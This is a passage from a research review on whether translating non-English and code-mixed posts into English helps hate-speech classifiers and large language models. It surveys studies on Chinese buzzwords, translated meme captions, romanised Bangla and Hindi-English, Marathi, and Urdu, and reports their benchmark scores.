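Coded words are likely to remain difficult because people keep inventing them, sometimes to get past moderation. *Cracking the Code* (2025) gives the Chinese example 小仙女, "little fairy", which once described beautiful women and is now widely used as a misogynistic phrase. The English translation is accurate but hides the insult. Another example is "txl", the initials of the Chinese word for homosexuality, which a translator could leave as three meaningless letters.

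A large recent test suggests that models often understand such words but don't reliably recognise the harmful ones. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CIBuzzBench*, collected 3,001 Chinese internet buzzwords, of which 427 are harmful in their usual online sense. They tested six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on three tasks:

- When the models had to choose the right English equivalent from four options, their average macro-F1 was 0.83 with English instructions and 0.85 with Chinese ones. Their mistakes were mostly literal translations or expressions with a similar function but a different meaning.
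- When they had to explain a word in English, human raters gave them an average of 3.3 to 3.4 out of 5.
- When they had to decide whether a word was harmful, average F1 for the harmful class was only 0.57 with English instructions and 0.59 with Chinese ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.66 in English.

The harmfulness test is harder than moderation in one respect, because the models saw each word without a surrounding post. It also didn't involve translating posts before classifying them. But it suggests that leaving a post in Chinese only partly solves the problem, because a model that hasn't learned what "little fairy" implies can misclassify the original post as well as mistranslate it.

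Some words may have no good equivalent in another language. In *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation*, annotators found that GPT-4o mini's Tamil translations softened insults and replaced slang with polite wording. They rated these translations 2.49 out of 5 on average, but even the reference translations, which people had selected or written, scored only 3.30. The study had only two Tamil annotators, so these results are tentative.

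### Hateful memes with translated captions

The broadest recent evidence against translating culturally specific material comes from a study of memes. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used six collections of memes, in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish. The study used Google Translate to translate each caption into the other five languages, but left the images unchanged, including any words inside them.

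The researchers then used seven vision-language models, which take in images and text together, to label the memes. These included Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, as well as smaller open models such as Qwen 2.5-VL and InstructBLIP. All seven did best with the original captions, and the researchers call the drop after translation universal. They recommend against relying only on translation for global moderation.

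The size of the loss is less clear. The paper shows scores for each pair of languages in heatmaps and gives no average, so an operator can't tell from its discussion whether to expect a loss of one point or ten. Many of those pairs, such as Arabic to Bengali, also don't involve translating into English.

A translation can be correct word for word and still mislead. In one Arabic meme, someone complains during a lovers' quarrel, "You made me hate girls." The Arabic verb is weaker here than the English "hate", and the line means something like "you've put me off dating". A model flagged the English translation as hate speech because it combined "hate" and "girls".

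Lost meaning probably doesn't explain the whole drop, though. Two native speakers rated 50 translated captions for each language pair on a scale up to 4. German captions translated into English scored 4.00 for both correctness and meaning, Arabic ones 3.75, Bengali ones 3.00 and Spanish ones 2.89. If the drop really affected every language, something other than bad translation must have lowered the German results. The English caption may no longer have matched the image, where any text was still in German. The German collection is also small, with 179 memes.

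This means the study doesn't show how much accuracy a pipeline for text-only posts would lose. The loss could be smaller than for memes, because a plain post has no untranslated image text to clash with its translation, or larger, because the classifier has no picture to fall back on if the translator drops the key word. The result still supports the general finding that translation removes useful information, which Artetxe and colleagues identified as one of several sources of error.

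### Direct classifiers also misread swear words

Classifiers can misunderstand idioms even in untranslated posts. *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection* (Nozza, 2021) found that multilingual models made much the same mistake with Italian swearing as GPT-3.5 made with the blasphemous outburst.

Nozza fine-tuned mBERT on tweets labelled for hatred of women or immigrants, then tested it on tweets in other languages. The model did badly on misogyny because of swear words such as the Italian "porca puttana" and the Spanish "puta". Both contain an insult to women, but people often use them just to express anger or surprise. A model fine-tuned without labelled Italian tweets treated the words as literal insults.

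| Tweets with these swear words | Number | Trained on other languages | Trained on the same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 294 | 9 correct (3%) | 291 correct (99%) |
| Spanish | 627 | 365 correct (58%) | 514 correct (82%) |

In detecting hatred of women in Italian, a model trained on English and Spanish had a macro-F1 of 0.440, compared with 0.808 for one trained on Italian. The gap was much smaller for hatred of immigrants, where the scores were 0.706 and 0.777. XLM-R, the stronger multilingual model, also scored lower on hatred of women when trained on English (0.604) than when trained on Italian (0.806).

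The gap would probably be smaller on an ordinary stream of posts. The researchers who built the datasets searched for keywords, so these swear words appeared in 29% of the Italian test tweets and 78% of the Spanish ones. Adding just 1% of the Italian training data, about 25 tweets, partly fixed the problem, raising the score of the model trained on English and Spanish from 0.440 to 0.660.

Translation might even have helped here. One of the Italian tweets uses "porca puttana" to complain about a broken washing machine, and Nozza's English version begins "how the hell". An English classifier could easily recognize that wording as harmless, but a literal translation would lead it to repeat mBERT's mistake. Nozza didn't test translation, so we don't know which would happen more often. The results do show that the advantage in Italian came from training on Italian examples rather than from reading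 the original text.

### Locating the errors with Multilingual HateCheck

Short test posts that each check one ability can distinguish a lost slur from a literal translation of harmless swearing, which a single F1 score can't do. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) contains 36,582 such posts in Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. Native speakers adapted them from an English original and were free to change idioms and slurs that would sound wrong in their language.

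The test cases cover 34 classifier abilities. One test covers hate expressed with slurs, another hateful profanity, and a third profanity that attacks nobody. Others mention groups such as Muslims or gay people in neutral or positive sentences. Many cases come from templates that differ only in the group named, so a tester can see whether a classifier protects some groups better than others.

Röttger and colleagues used the cases to test a direct classifier, a version of XLM-R with extra training on tweets, which they had fine-tuned on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese hate speech. Although it had a macro-F1 of 0.847 on held-out Spanish tweets, it correctly classified only 43% of the Spanish test cases that expressed hate with slurs, compared with 99% of those that contained harmless profanity.

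They didn't test translation, but an operator could run every case through both a direct classifier and a translation pipeline, then compare accuracy on each test. The errors described above should appear in different places:

| Translation error | Where accuracy should fall after translation |
|---|---|
| A slur becomes a harmless word | Hate expressed with slurs |
| A harmless swear word becomes a literal insult | Harmless uses of profanity |
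| A group name disappears | Hateful template cases about that group, but not the same cases about other groups |
| A coded spelling becomes its literal meaning | Mandarin cases with a similar-sounding character |

The last test includes a threat in which the writer replaces 杀 ("kill") with 沙 ("sand"), which sounds similar. A literal translation would lose the threat. Other cases test alternative spellings, including Arabic and Mandarin written in Latin letters.

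A fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the translator is at fault, because the English classifier may be worse than the direct one at recognising slurs. For each post the pipeline mislabels, the operator could ask a bilingual person for a faithful English translation and run the English classifier on it. A better translator might fix the cases where the label becomes correct, but the operator needs a better classifier for those where it stays wrong.

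The suite would miss some of the errors described in this section. It has no tests for coded numbers or for compliments that have become insults. It also leaves out reclaimed slurs and slurs with a second, harmless meaning, because most of its languages have no direct equivalents. Its cases average 8.5 words. They began as English sentences, so they may be easier to translate back into English than real posts. About 70% of the cases are hateful, a far higher share than on a real platform.

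Tamil, Urdu and many other languages are also missing. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) provides similar tests for low-resource languages of Southeast Asia. For a language without a test suite, native speakers could start with a few dozen pairs of posts, one hateful and one harmless, that use the same slur or swear word, and check whether translation preserves the difference.

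## Code-mixed and romanised posts

Speakers of some languages mostly type in Latin letters online. *BANTH* (Haider, Shifat and colleagues, 2024) describes romanised Bangla as dominant because so many users know English keyboards. An operator can translate such a post into English, transliterate it (put the same words into the language's own script) or classify it as typed. Training a classifier on similar posts has the best support so far. Translation has brought little or no benefit in the hate speech tests described below, and the evidence for transliteration comes mainly from other tasks.

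### One post, three treatments

The invented post "is city me to sab log lazy h" means "everyone in this city is lazy". It has two English words, "city" and "lazy", and six Hindi ones. Four of the Hindi words look like English:

| As typed | In Devanagari, the Hindi script | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| is | इस | this |
| me | में | in |
| to | तो | adds emphasis |
| log | लोग | people |

*PHINC* (Srivastava and Singh, 2020) gives "is", "me" and "to" as examples of words whose language can't be identified without context. Because six of the post's eight words look English, a language identifier could label the whole post as English. The pipeline would then skip translation and give the English classifier a string of words that makes no sense in English.

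Setting the source language to Hindi can also make a translator mistranslate words that are already in English. Srivastava and Singh tried a half-English post that ended by offering "mera room" ("my room") to anyone. Google Translate, set to detect the language, returned the post unchanged. Bing, set to Hindi, translated the English words too, turning "and" into "egg" and "a" into "coming", probably because they resemble the Hindi words "anda" and "aa".

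Transliteration would turn the invented post into "इस city में तो सब लोग lazy हैं". Each Hindi word would then have its standard spelling, which a classifier trained on Devanagari can recognise. But the system has to identify which words are Hindi. If it mistakes "log" for English and leaves it unchanged, the post loses its word for "people".

Classifying the post as typed avoids these errors, but the classifier must then handle inconsistent spelling. For example, people type the Hindi for "hurry" as "jaldi", "jldi" or "jldiii". Das, Banerjee and Mukherjee (2022), in *Data Bootstrapping Approaches to Improve Low Resource Abusive Language Detection*, removed and swapped letters in test posts to imitate typos, and their classifiers' scores fell gradually as they altered more of the text.

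### How well systems translate mixed text

PHINC pairs 13,738 romanised Hindi-English sentences from social media with English translations by student annotators. Srivastava and Singh used 50 of these sentences to test translation systems with BLEU-1. This metric measures the share of a translation's words that also appear in a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Google scored 0.14 and Bing 0.139. Using Google to translate only the Hindi parts raised the score to 0.153.

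Those averages may exaggerate how bad the translations were. In one sentence, Google mistook "laundon" ("lads") for "laundries". Srivastava and Singh rated the translation poor, but its BLEU-1 was 0.27, almost twice the average. PHINC also can't show whether translation preserves insults, because the annotators skipped every sentence with abusive words.

Gautam, Gupta and Shrivastava (2021) found in *Translate and Classify* that training on code-mixed text greatly improved translation. They fine-tuned mBART, a multilingual model, on 1.6 million pairs of Hindi and English sentences. It scored 16.7 out of 100 on PHINC test sentences using the standard version of BLEU, which counts matching phrases as well as words. Further training on a much smaller set of code-mixed sentences raised the score to 33.0.

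One system transliterates posts before translating them. It converted "Sabse bakwaas was pin ball" to "सबसे बकवास was pin ball", then translated that as "The worst was the pin ball". An operator can therefore combine the two steps, although a transliteration error can carry over into the translation.

More recent evidence on large language models covers the opposite direction, from English into code-mixed text. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026), annotators found that a model could write fluent, appropriate Hindi-English versions of English sentences. Results were less consistent for Bengali-English, and Marathi-English output often followed English word order too closely. A model that writes good Hindi-English probably also understands it better than Google Translate did in 2020. But many of the outputs included Devanagari, whereas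 people mostly type casual Hindi-English in Latin letters, and writing tidy mixed sentences is easier than making sense of someone else's abbreviations.

### Gains on sentiment and inference

Gautam and colleagues also tested whether translation helps classification, but hate speech wasn't one of their tasks. They chose two others:

- **Inference.** Given a conversation from a Hindi film, the model had to decide whether a statement followed from it or contradicted it. Accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 63.1% for the best earlier system, a gain of 12.4 points.
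- **Sentiment.** The model had to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Weighted F1 rose from 59.35 to 64.6, a gain of about 5.3 points.

These gains don't isolate the effect of translation. The best earlier systems for both tasks used mBERT, while Gautam and colleagues used stronger English models that had already been trained on large English datasets for the same task. A strong multilingual model trained on the same English data might have achieved much of the same improvement without translation.

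The sentiment results also give some reason for caution about hate speech. The system labelled only 52% of negative tweets correctly and labelled 37% as neutral. Translation may have softened some of the mislabelled tweets, or the English model may have misread them. Gautam and colleagues didn't separate these two sources of error.

### Romanised Bangla with and without translation

BANTH tests translation directly on hate speech. It contains 37,350 romanised Bangla comments from 26 YouTube channels, averaging ten words each. Three annotators labelled each comment as hateful or not, then assigned the hateful ones, about 27%, to one or more of seven categories. Personal offence was the largest category, with 6,964 comments, while religion, gender and origin had 546 labels between them. Much of the content labelled hateful is therefore closer to toxicity than to hate speech.

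Haider and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label the 3,735 test comments. In some versions of the prompt, they asked it to first translate the comment into English or convert it to standard Bangla. They also fine-tuned smaller models on the training comments, including TB-mBERT, a version of mBERT with extra pretraining on romanised Bangla.

| Method | Conversion | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
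| GPT-4o, plain prompt | None | 70.05 | 74.30% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | English | 69.38 | 72.96% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | Standard Bangla | 69.63 | 72.70% |
| GPT-4o, asked to explain | None | 69.91 | 74.16% |
| GPT-4o, asked to explain | English | 70.19 | 73.84% |
| GPT-4o, asked to explain | Standard Bangla | 70.34 | 73.65% |
| GPT-4o, asked to explain, with examples | None | 70.70 | 75.15% |
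| mBERT, fine-tuned | None | 74.97 | 80.37% |
| XLM-R, fine-tuned | None | 77.35 | 81.37% |
| TB-mBERT, fine-tuned | None | 77.36 | 82.57% |

The abstract describes translation-based prompting as the best method without examples, and the text says it beats the plain prompt by about 8%. The table shows a gain of only 0.29 points in macro-F1, which could easily be chance. Translation-based prompting also produced about 24 fewer correct labels than the plain prompt. The 8% may come from comparing different models, since GPT-3.5 scored 61.44 with the plain prompt, almost nine points below the best GPT-4o result.

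Translation also made little difference when GPT-4o had to name the categories of hate. With translation into English and an explanation, macro-F1 was 36.25, compared with 36.07 for the plain prompt. A prompt that asked for a step-by-step explanation without translation scored 36.67.

Unlike the classifier in an ordinary pipeline, GPT-4o still had access to the original comment after translating it. This should have limited the damage from mistranslation but didn't prevent it. One comment says a woman may be "from some slum in India". GPT-4o's translation placed her in Calcutta instead, and the model detected nothing hateful, although it had detected a derogatory stereotype without the translation step. It also translated an accusation of grovelling to political parties as a statement that people were "involved with the political party".

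Translation helped with some comments. GPT-4o found no clear sign of hate in an untranslated comment that means "shut up, killer sycophant", but cited the reference to killing after translating it. Haider and colleagues observe that GPT-4o translates more literally when told to translate, which may help with plain threats but hurt with idioms.

The fine-tuned models have a much clearer lead of about seven points over any GPT-4o prompt. But GPT-4o with a few examples and no translation was better at naming the categories, with a macro-F1 of 39.53 compared with 30.17 for the best fine-tuned model. Macro-F1 gives rare categories the same weight as common ones, and some categories had very few training comments, such as body shaming with 68.

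### Translation when posts are in their own script

Das and colleagues pooled 14 datasets in eight languages and counted both hateful and offensive posts as abusive. They left code-mixed posts out of their translation test because they expected the translations to be inaccurate. Their translation results for Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu therefore apply only to posts in those languages' own scripts.

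The table below gives macro-F1 for MuRIL, the model pretrained on Indian languages, after training on English posts. The researchers tested it on posts either as written or in Google's English translation. For the last two columns, they first trained it further on 64 labelled posts in the test language, either as written or in translation.

| Language | As written, no labels | Translated, no labels | As written, 64 labels | Translated, 64 labels |
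|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.510 | 0.595 | 0.755 | 0.704 |
| Hindi | 0.533 | 0.571 | 0.751 | 0.719 |
| Marathi | 0.468 | 0.519 | 0.801 | 0.696 |
| Urdu | 0.462 | 0.507 | 0.811 | 0.644 |

Translation did better than the original text in all four languages when there were no labelled posts, but worse in all four with only 64. MuRIL was pretrained on these languages, so it apparently needed only a few examples to apply what it had learned from English abuse to the original text.

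Training on a related language worked even better when the target language had no labels. Without any translation, MuRIL scored 0.763 on Bengali after training on Urdu, 0.732 on Hindi after training on Marathi, and 0.813 on Marathi and 0.804 on Urdu after training on Hindi. This supports MACD's finding that related languages are more useful than English translation, and the translation scores are more believable here. However, the comparison puts translation at a disadvantage because the English text was classified by a multilingual model rather than a stronger English-only model.

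Das and colleagues blame translation errors and softened wording for the poor results. Google turned a Bengali slur that literally means "child of a dog" into "You're a puppy", which reads as harmless or even affectionate.

### Is the Latin script the problem?

Hindi and Urdu are very similar in everyday speech but use different scripts. MuRIL trained on Hindi still scored 0.804 on Urdu. The same model scored only 0.322 on Roman Urdu, which is Urdu written in Latin letters, and training on Urdu in its own script gave 0.347. A program that flagged nothing would score about 0.29 on these Roman Urdu posts, so both models were probably missing most of the abuse.

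Converting Roman Urdu to Urdu script before classifying it might help, but the Latin script can't be the whole explanation for the poor results on Roman Urdu, because a model trained on romanised Hindi-English posts scored only 0.354 on it. The datasets also differ in content, with about 59% of the Roman Urdu posts counted as abusive, compared with 36% of the Hindi-English ones. Transliterating the Roman Urdu test posts and running the Urdu-trained model again would show how much of the problem is the script.

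Studies of other tasks suggest that transliteration can work. *A Two-Way Street* (Mazumder and Anil, 2026), a survey of research on code-mixing, cites a test by Guellil and others on sentiment analysis of Arabizi, which is Arabic in Latin letters. Automatic transliteration into Arabic script gave an F1 of 76%, compared with 78% for manual transliteration, so better transliteration would have added little.

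Whether to transliterate or translate is less clear. Mazumder and Anil cite Gupta and others, who got better results from transliterating code-mixed questions than from translating them, and Ho and others, who found that translation helped with sentiment analysis. Mazumder and Anil suggest that the best choice depends on the task and script, but they found no study that tests this.

A test in *Neither Here Nor There* indicates that the benefit of transliterating posts into Devanagari also depends on the classifier. The test compared models' internal representations of an English sentence with those of 11 Devanagari sentences, one of which was its translation. XLM-R matched the English sentence to its translation 59% of the time. After further pretraining on romanised Hindi-English text, the figure fell to 15%, not far above the 9% expected by chance. A version whose further pretraining also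 included Devanagari reached 83%. Transliteration could therefore make detection worse if the model has mostly seen romanised Hindi.

### Training classifiers to read mixed text

HingBERT is a family of models pretrained on about 53 million Hindi-English sentences from Twitter. In *On Importance of Code-Mixed Embeddings for Hate Speech Identification*, Jagdale, Khade and colleagues (2024) found that HingBERT outperformed BERT on two collections of code-mixed hate speech. Standard BERT was pretrained on English text, so it is a weak baseline, and the study didn't test translation. The result still shows that pretraining on code-mixed text helps a model classify untranslated posts.

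The benefit of extra pretraining depends on the starting model. In the BANTH experiments, pretraining on 243,000 romanised Bangla texts raised mBERT's macro-F1 from 74.97 to 77.36 but slightly lowered XLM-R's, from 77.35 to 77.04. An operator who can start from XLM-R may therefore gain nothing from collecting a large unlabelled set of romanised posts.

Labelled posts in the separate languages can also help. Mazumder, Kumar and Patro (2024) trained several multilingual models on about 3,200 Hindi-English tweets, then added labelled Hindi posts in Devanagari and labelled English posts. The best F1 for the hateful class rose from 0.54 to 0.63. Adding 200 posts in each language raised MuRIL's score from 0.54 to 0.62, and adding more did not steadily improve it.

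Mazumder and colleagues also trained models without any mixed tweets. The best score was 0.60 with Hindi posts alone and 0.54 with English posts alone. A program that flagged every tweet would score 0.53, so the English training data was almost useless by this measure. Training on Hindi posts worked better even though they were in a different script from most of the test tweets. The researchers suggest this is because Hindi supplies most of the words in the mixed tweets and the two datasets share a cultural context.

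Das and colleagues seem to contradict this. Using the same collection of Hindi-English tweets, they found that training MuRIL on all their datasets together lowered its macro-F1 from 0.693 to 0.622. The proportion of mixed tweets in the training data may explain the difference. English posts made up almost half of their pooled data and the Hindi-English tweets less than 2%, so the mixed tweets had little influence on training. Mazumder and colleagues added at most about two and a half times as many single-language posts as they had mixed tweets. Mazumder and Anil list the right proportion as an open question.

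### Evidence for each script

Code-mixed and romanised posts also seem to need more labels than posts in a language's own script. The table below gives Das and colleagues' best macro-F1 scores for untranslated posts. The first score is after training on other languages plus 64 labelled posts of the type shown, and the second is after training on the full set for that type.

| Posts | 64 labelled posts | Full training set |
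|---|---|---|
| Urdu, own script | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Marathi, own script | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Bengali, own script | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Hindi, own script | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Kannada-English | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Tamil-English | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Malayalam-English | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Hindi-English | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Roman Urdu | 0.56 | 0.81 |

All four languages written in their own script scored higher with 64 labels than any mixed or romanised group. An operator who wants to classify romanised posts directly should therefore plan to label thousands of them, though differences between the datasets may account for part of the gap.

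The evidence favours leaving Tamil-English posts untranslated, since translation lowered F1 by 0.14 in the fine-tuning experiment on anti-LGBTQ comments. Kakarla and Bulusu Venkata's Telugu-English comparison also favours untranslated posts, but they don't describe which script the posts used or how much English the posts contained. For romanised Bangla, translation did not reliably improve GPT-4o's performance, and a fine-tuned classifier clearly outperformed GPT-4o.

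It is less clear whether to translate Hindi-English posts. Transliteration followed by translation worked well on sentiment and inference, while using HingBERT and adding Hindi posts improved hate speech detection without translation. Testing both approaches on the same labelled tweets would show which detects hate speech better. For Roman Urdu, fine-tuning on labelled Roman Urdu posts is the only method covered here with good results. For Arabizi, transliteration is a reasonable first thing to try, but sentiment scores can't show whether it preserves slurs.

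## Whether large language models still need a translation step

Conventional pipelines translate posts because their classifier works only in English. A large language model can process an Urdu or Marathi post directly, so translation is optional and may add errors. *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025), a study of prompting in several languages, found that translating into English still helped in low-resource languages. It also argues that translation loses nuance and cultural context, and that in principle a universal model should not need to go through one language to handle another.

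The case against translating is strongest for large models and widely used languages. Smaller models often do better with translation on other tasks, but the main evidence that it helps them detect hate speech is unreliable. Nobody appears to have published a test of a late-2026 model on the same hand-labelled posts in both the original language and English translation.

### Why losing information can still improve the labels

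The claim that translation only discards information has a mathematical basis. Let *Y* be the correct label, *X* the original post and *T(X)* its translation. Then

$$I(Y; T(X)) \le I(Y; X)$$

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. Anything the translation reveals about the label was already in the original. A perfect reader of the original could therefore never do worse than a perfect reader of the translation.

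Translating a post into English can help an imperfect model classify it, even though the translation adds no information about the post. Suppose a model has seen thousands of English threats in training and only a handful in Urdu. It may miss a threat in the original Urdu, yet translate it correctly and detect it in English.

The argument against translating therefore also depends on the model classifying posts about as well in the original language as in English. If the model is clearly better in English, translation helps only when that advantage exceeds the accuracy lost in translation.

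### Do models read other languages as well as English?

*Better to Ask in English* (Dey, Tarannum and colleagues, 2024) tested this premise on English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, though not on hate speech. Three models answered inference questions from XNLI and assigned sentences to one of seven topics. The table gives their macro-F1 scores, out of 100, with instructions written by a native speaker of each language.

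| Task | Model | English | Bangla | Hindi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | GPT-4 | 86.8 | 69.1 | 72.0 | 64.8 |
| Inference | Gemini Pro | 73.4 | 61.7 | 61.7 | 46.1 |
| Inference | Llama 2 70B | 58.8 | 36.7 | 38.6 | 35.6 |
| Topic | GPT-4 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 83.0 | 84.5 |
| Topic | Gemini Pro | 82.7 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 77.9 |
| Topic | Llama 2 70B | 57.4 | 17.2 | 8.2 | 5.1 |

GPT-4 recognised topics equally well in all four languages, so translation could hardly have helped it there. On inference, it scored 22 points lower in Urdu than in English. The same model can therefore do better in English on one task but not on another. A model can recognise a topic from a few familiar words, but inference depends on the exact meaning of a sentence. Hate speech detection probably involves both kinds of problem, since some posts contain an obvious slur and others only imply an insult.

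These gaps show the most that translation could help, and the actual gain would be smaller. The English inference items are the originals, and the Hindi and Urdu items are human translations of them, whereas a real Urdu post has no flawless English original for translation to recover. The Bangla items are machine translations from English, so some of the Bangla gap may come from poor translation.

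Dey and colleagues translated the *instructions* between languages but did not translate the test items. Kara-Isitt and colleagues therefore misread the study when they cite it as finding that translating inputs into English beats prompting in the original language. Translating the instructions made little difference for GPT-4 on Urdu inference, where it scored 64.8 with the native speaker's instructions and between 65 and 67 with translated ones. But on Urdu topics, instructions translated from Hindi lowered its score from 84.5 to 68.6.

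The paper's text mistakenly reports that translated instructions raised the Bangla inference score from 69.05 to 86.81. The results table gives 86.81 as the English score and 70.54 as the Bangla score, so translation helped far less than the text suggests.

### Translating outside or inside the model

Developers can add translation to a language model in three ways, which expose the model to different risks:

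| Set-up | Who translates | What the model reads when it labels the post |
|---|---|---|
| Separate system | Google Translate, NLLB or similar | English only |
| Two calls | The same language model, in a first call | English only |
| Single prompt | The same language model, just before it gives a label | Original and English |

When translation and classification are done by separate systems or in separate calls, the classifier receives only the translation, so it can't detect a slur that the translation left out. When a single prompt covers both steps, the model still has access to the original post, so no information is lost. It can still misclassify the post by relying on its own bad translation, as GPT-4o sometimes did with romanised Bangla.

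Developers can also translate only part of a prompt. *Beyond English* (2025) found that this consistently worked better on general language tasks than translating all of the prompt or none of it. For hate speech detection, an operator could write the instructions in English and leave the post in its original language, as Kara-Isitt and colleagues did with Urdu posts.

### Chain-of-translation prompting in Marathi

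A small Marathi test compares translating outside the model with translating inside it. Deshpande, Kowtal and Joshi (2024), in *Chain-of-Translation Prompting (CoTR)*, took about 100 sentences from a dataset labelled as hate or non-hate. Five models labelled each sentence in three ways: directly, after writing an English translation in the same response, and after Google Translate had put it into English. The published error rates correspond to these numbers of mistakes in 101 sentences:

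| Model | Original only | Translation in a single prompt | Google Translate first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17 | 13 | 27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 22 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21 | 15 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41 | 37 | 33 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22 | 30 | 27 |

The single prompt reduced errors for four of the five models, while Google Translate reduced them for only two. GPT-4o made ten more mistakes with Google's translations than with the original Marathi. Llama 3.1 8B, which performed worst on the original Marathi, gained the most from Google Translate.

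Most of these differences are small. Four fewer mistakes in 101 sentences could easily be chance. All five models were also tested on the same sentences, so an unusual sample would have affected them all. GPT-4o mini's improvement of 12 is less likely to be chance.

Deshpande and colleagues read the translations and found that Google's were often too literal, while those from the GPT models kept more of the meaning. Gemma often mistranslated hateful comments or left out the hateful part, which may be why it did worse with the single prompt.

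The single prompt may help because translating makes the model write out the meaning of the sentence before it answers, not because the translation is in English. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) reports results that fit this explanation. When models matched new claims with existing fact-checks, translation generally helped, but it added little once the model was reasoning step by step. Deshpande and colleagues could test this explanation by asking the models to paraphrase each sentence in Marathi before labelling it.

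One of their examples also shows that translation can change a label without improving it. The sentence mocks people at an Indian news channel for flattering the governing party and its leader. The model labelled it non-hate in Marathi and hate after translating it. The prompt was about "hatredness" in general, but mocking people for flattering a politician isn't hate speech under the UN's working definition.

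An operator could also train a classifier on the Marathi dataset, which has about 37,500 labelled sentences, but Deshpande and colleagues didn't include one in their comparison. Bokaei and colleagues found that fine-tuned models of 4 to 8 billion parameters beat GPT-4o prompted without examples in all 14 languages they tested, and neither approach used translation. Marathi wasn't one of those languages, but the result suggests that an operator with thousands of labels should try fine-tuning before refining a prompt.

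### A translation prompt that produced no translation

*Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* (Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser, 2025) tested a wider range of prompts in eight non-English languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Spanish. The models included versions of Llama, Qwen, Aya and BloomZ. No single prompt worked best everywhere, and fine-tuned classifiers generally did better than the prompted models on real posts.

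One study tested a prompt that asked the model to translate the post into English before deciding whether it was hateful. Among prompts without examples, this one did best in only 3 of 59 combinations of model and language. The result is weaker evidence against translating than it seems, because the models never wrote a translation. They had to answer yes or no within ten tokens (words or word fragments).

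The experiment therefore tested whether mentioning translation in the prompt improves a direct answer, and it rarely did. It doesn't show how well the models would have done if they had written out a translation before answering. Raising the output limit and reading the label from the end of the response would test this with the same posts and models.

### Llama as the judge

In *Translate, then Detect*, Bell and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to label posts as toxic or not, either in the original language or after it had translated them into English in a separate call. They also gave Llama's translations to toxic-bert, the conventional English classifier. Because Llama gave labels without scores, they compared accuracy instead of AUC.

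Overall, translation did slightly better across the 17 languages. In six of the seven low-resource languages, Llama did better on its translations than on the originals. Toxic-bert did better still, also coming out ahead in six of the seven. Bell and colleagues conclude that small language models are poor classifiers in such languages, and that using a conventional classifier on translations is safer.

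But those seven are Amharic, Hebrew and the five Indian languages for which someone probably read the hate and non-hate labels the wrong way round. If so, the true accuracy in each Indian language is 100% minus the reported figure, so every apparent win in those languages is a loss.

Under that assumption, translation's six wins would fall to three if its one loss was in an Indian language, or to one if the loss was in Amharic or Hebrew. The same applies to toxic-bert's six wins. Either way, Llama would have labelled posts in most of these languages better without translation, which is the opposite of the published conclusion.

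Until someone checks the labels, the experiment is no basis for choosing a method in a low-resource language.

### Why language resources can push the benefit either way

Bell and colleagues report two trends that seem to conflict. With conventional classifiers, translation helped more in languages with more web text. With Llama as the judge, it helped more in languages with less. Both can be true, because the two experiments used different models to read the original. These invented scores show how:

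| Method | Score | Little web text | Plenty of web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional classifier | Original | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| | Translated | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| | Gain | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Small language model | Original | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| | Translated | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| | Gain | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Translation gives better results in the better-resourced language for both the conventional multilingual classifier and the large language model. The classifier is mediocre in both languages, so it gains more from translation as translations improve. The language model already handles the better-resourced language well, so translation adds little there.

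Bell and colleagues' figures can't confirm this explanation because both trends depend on the languages with doubtful labels. Results from other tasks fit the part about language models. In knowledge tests, for example, Wu and colleagues found that translation helped most in low-resource languages.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (November 2026) also shows that the effect of translation depends on what it is compared with. The study tested a Llama model and a Qwen model on claims paired with the correct evidence, in the original language and in machine translation.

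| Model | Language | Original | Translated into English | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Romanian | 17.9% | 50.5% | 32.6 |
| Llama | Greek | 24.7% | 64.2% | 39.5 |
| Qwen | Romanian | 34.2% | 42.6% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | Greek | 46.8% | 51.1% | 4.2 |

Llama did worse than Qwen on the original text and gained far more from translation, but it still scored only 50.5% on translated Romanian, compared with 80% on English. Fact-checking depends less on slang and slurs than hate speech detection does, so the gains could be smaller for hateful posts. Still, the results refute the general claim that language models no longer benefit from translation.

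### Five models on Urdu posts

Kara-Isitt and colleagues' August 2026 study is the largest recent comparison on hate speech itself. It covers six datasets: three in Urdu script (2,572 posts in total), one in Roman Urdu (835 posts), one mixing Roman Urdu and English (989 posts), and one in English as a control (1,000 posts). The researchers call the first five "Urdu-script" datasets, although two of them use Latin letters.

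Each model labelled a post as hate, offensive or normal, translated it in a separate call and then labelled its own translation with the same instructions. The table gives the share of posts whose label changed and the share that the model labelled hate or offensive only in English. The last column is the difference between these two shares.

| Model | Label changed | Flagged only in English | Other changes |
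|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 4.3% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3% | 3.6% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 2.4% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 6.5% | 20.8% |
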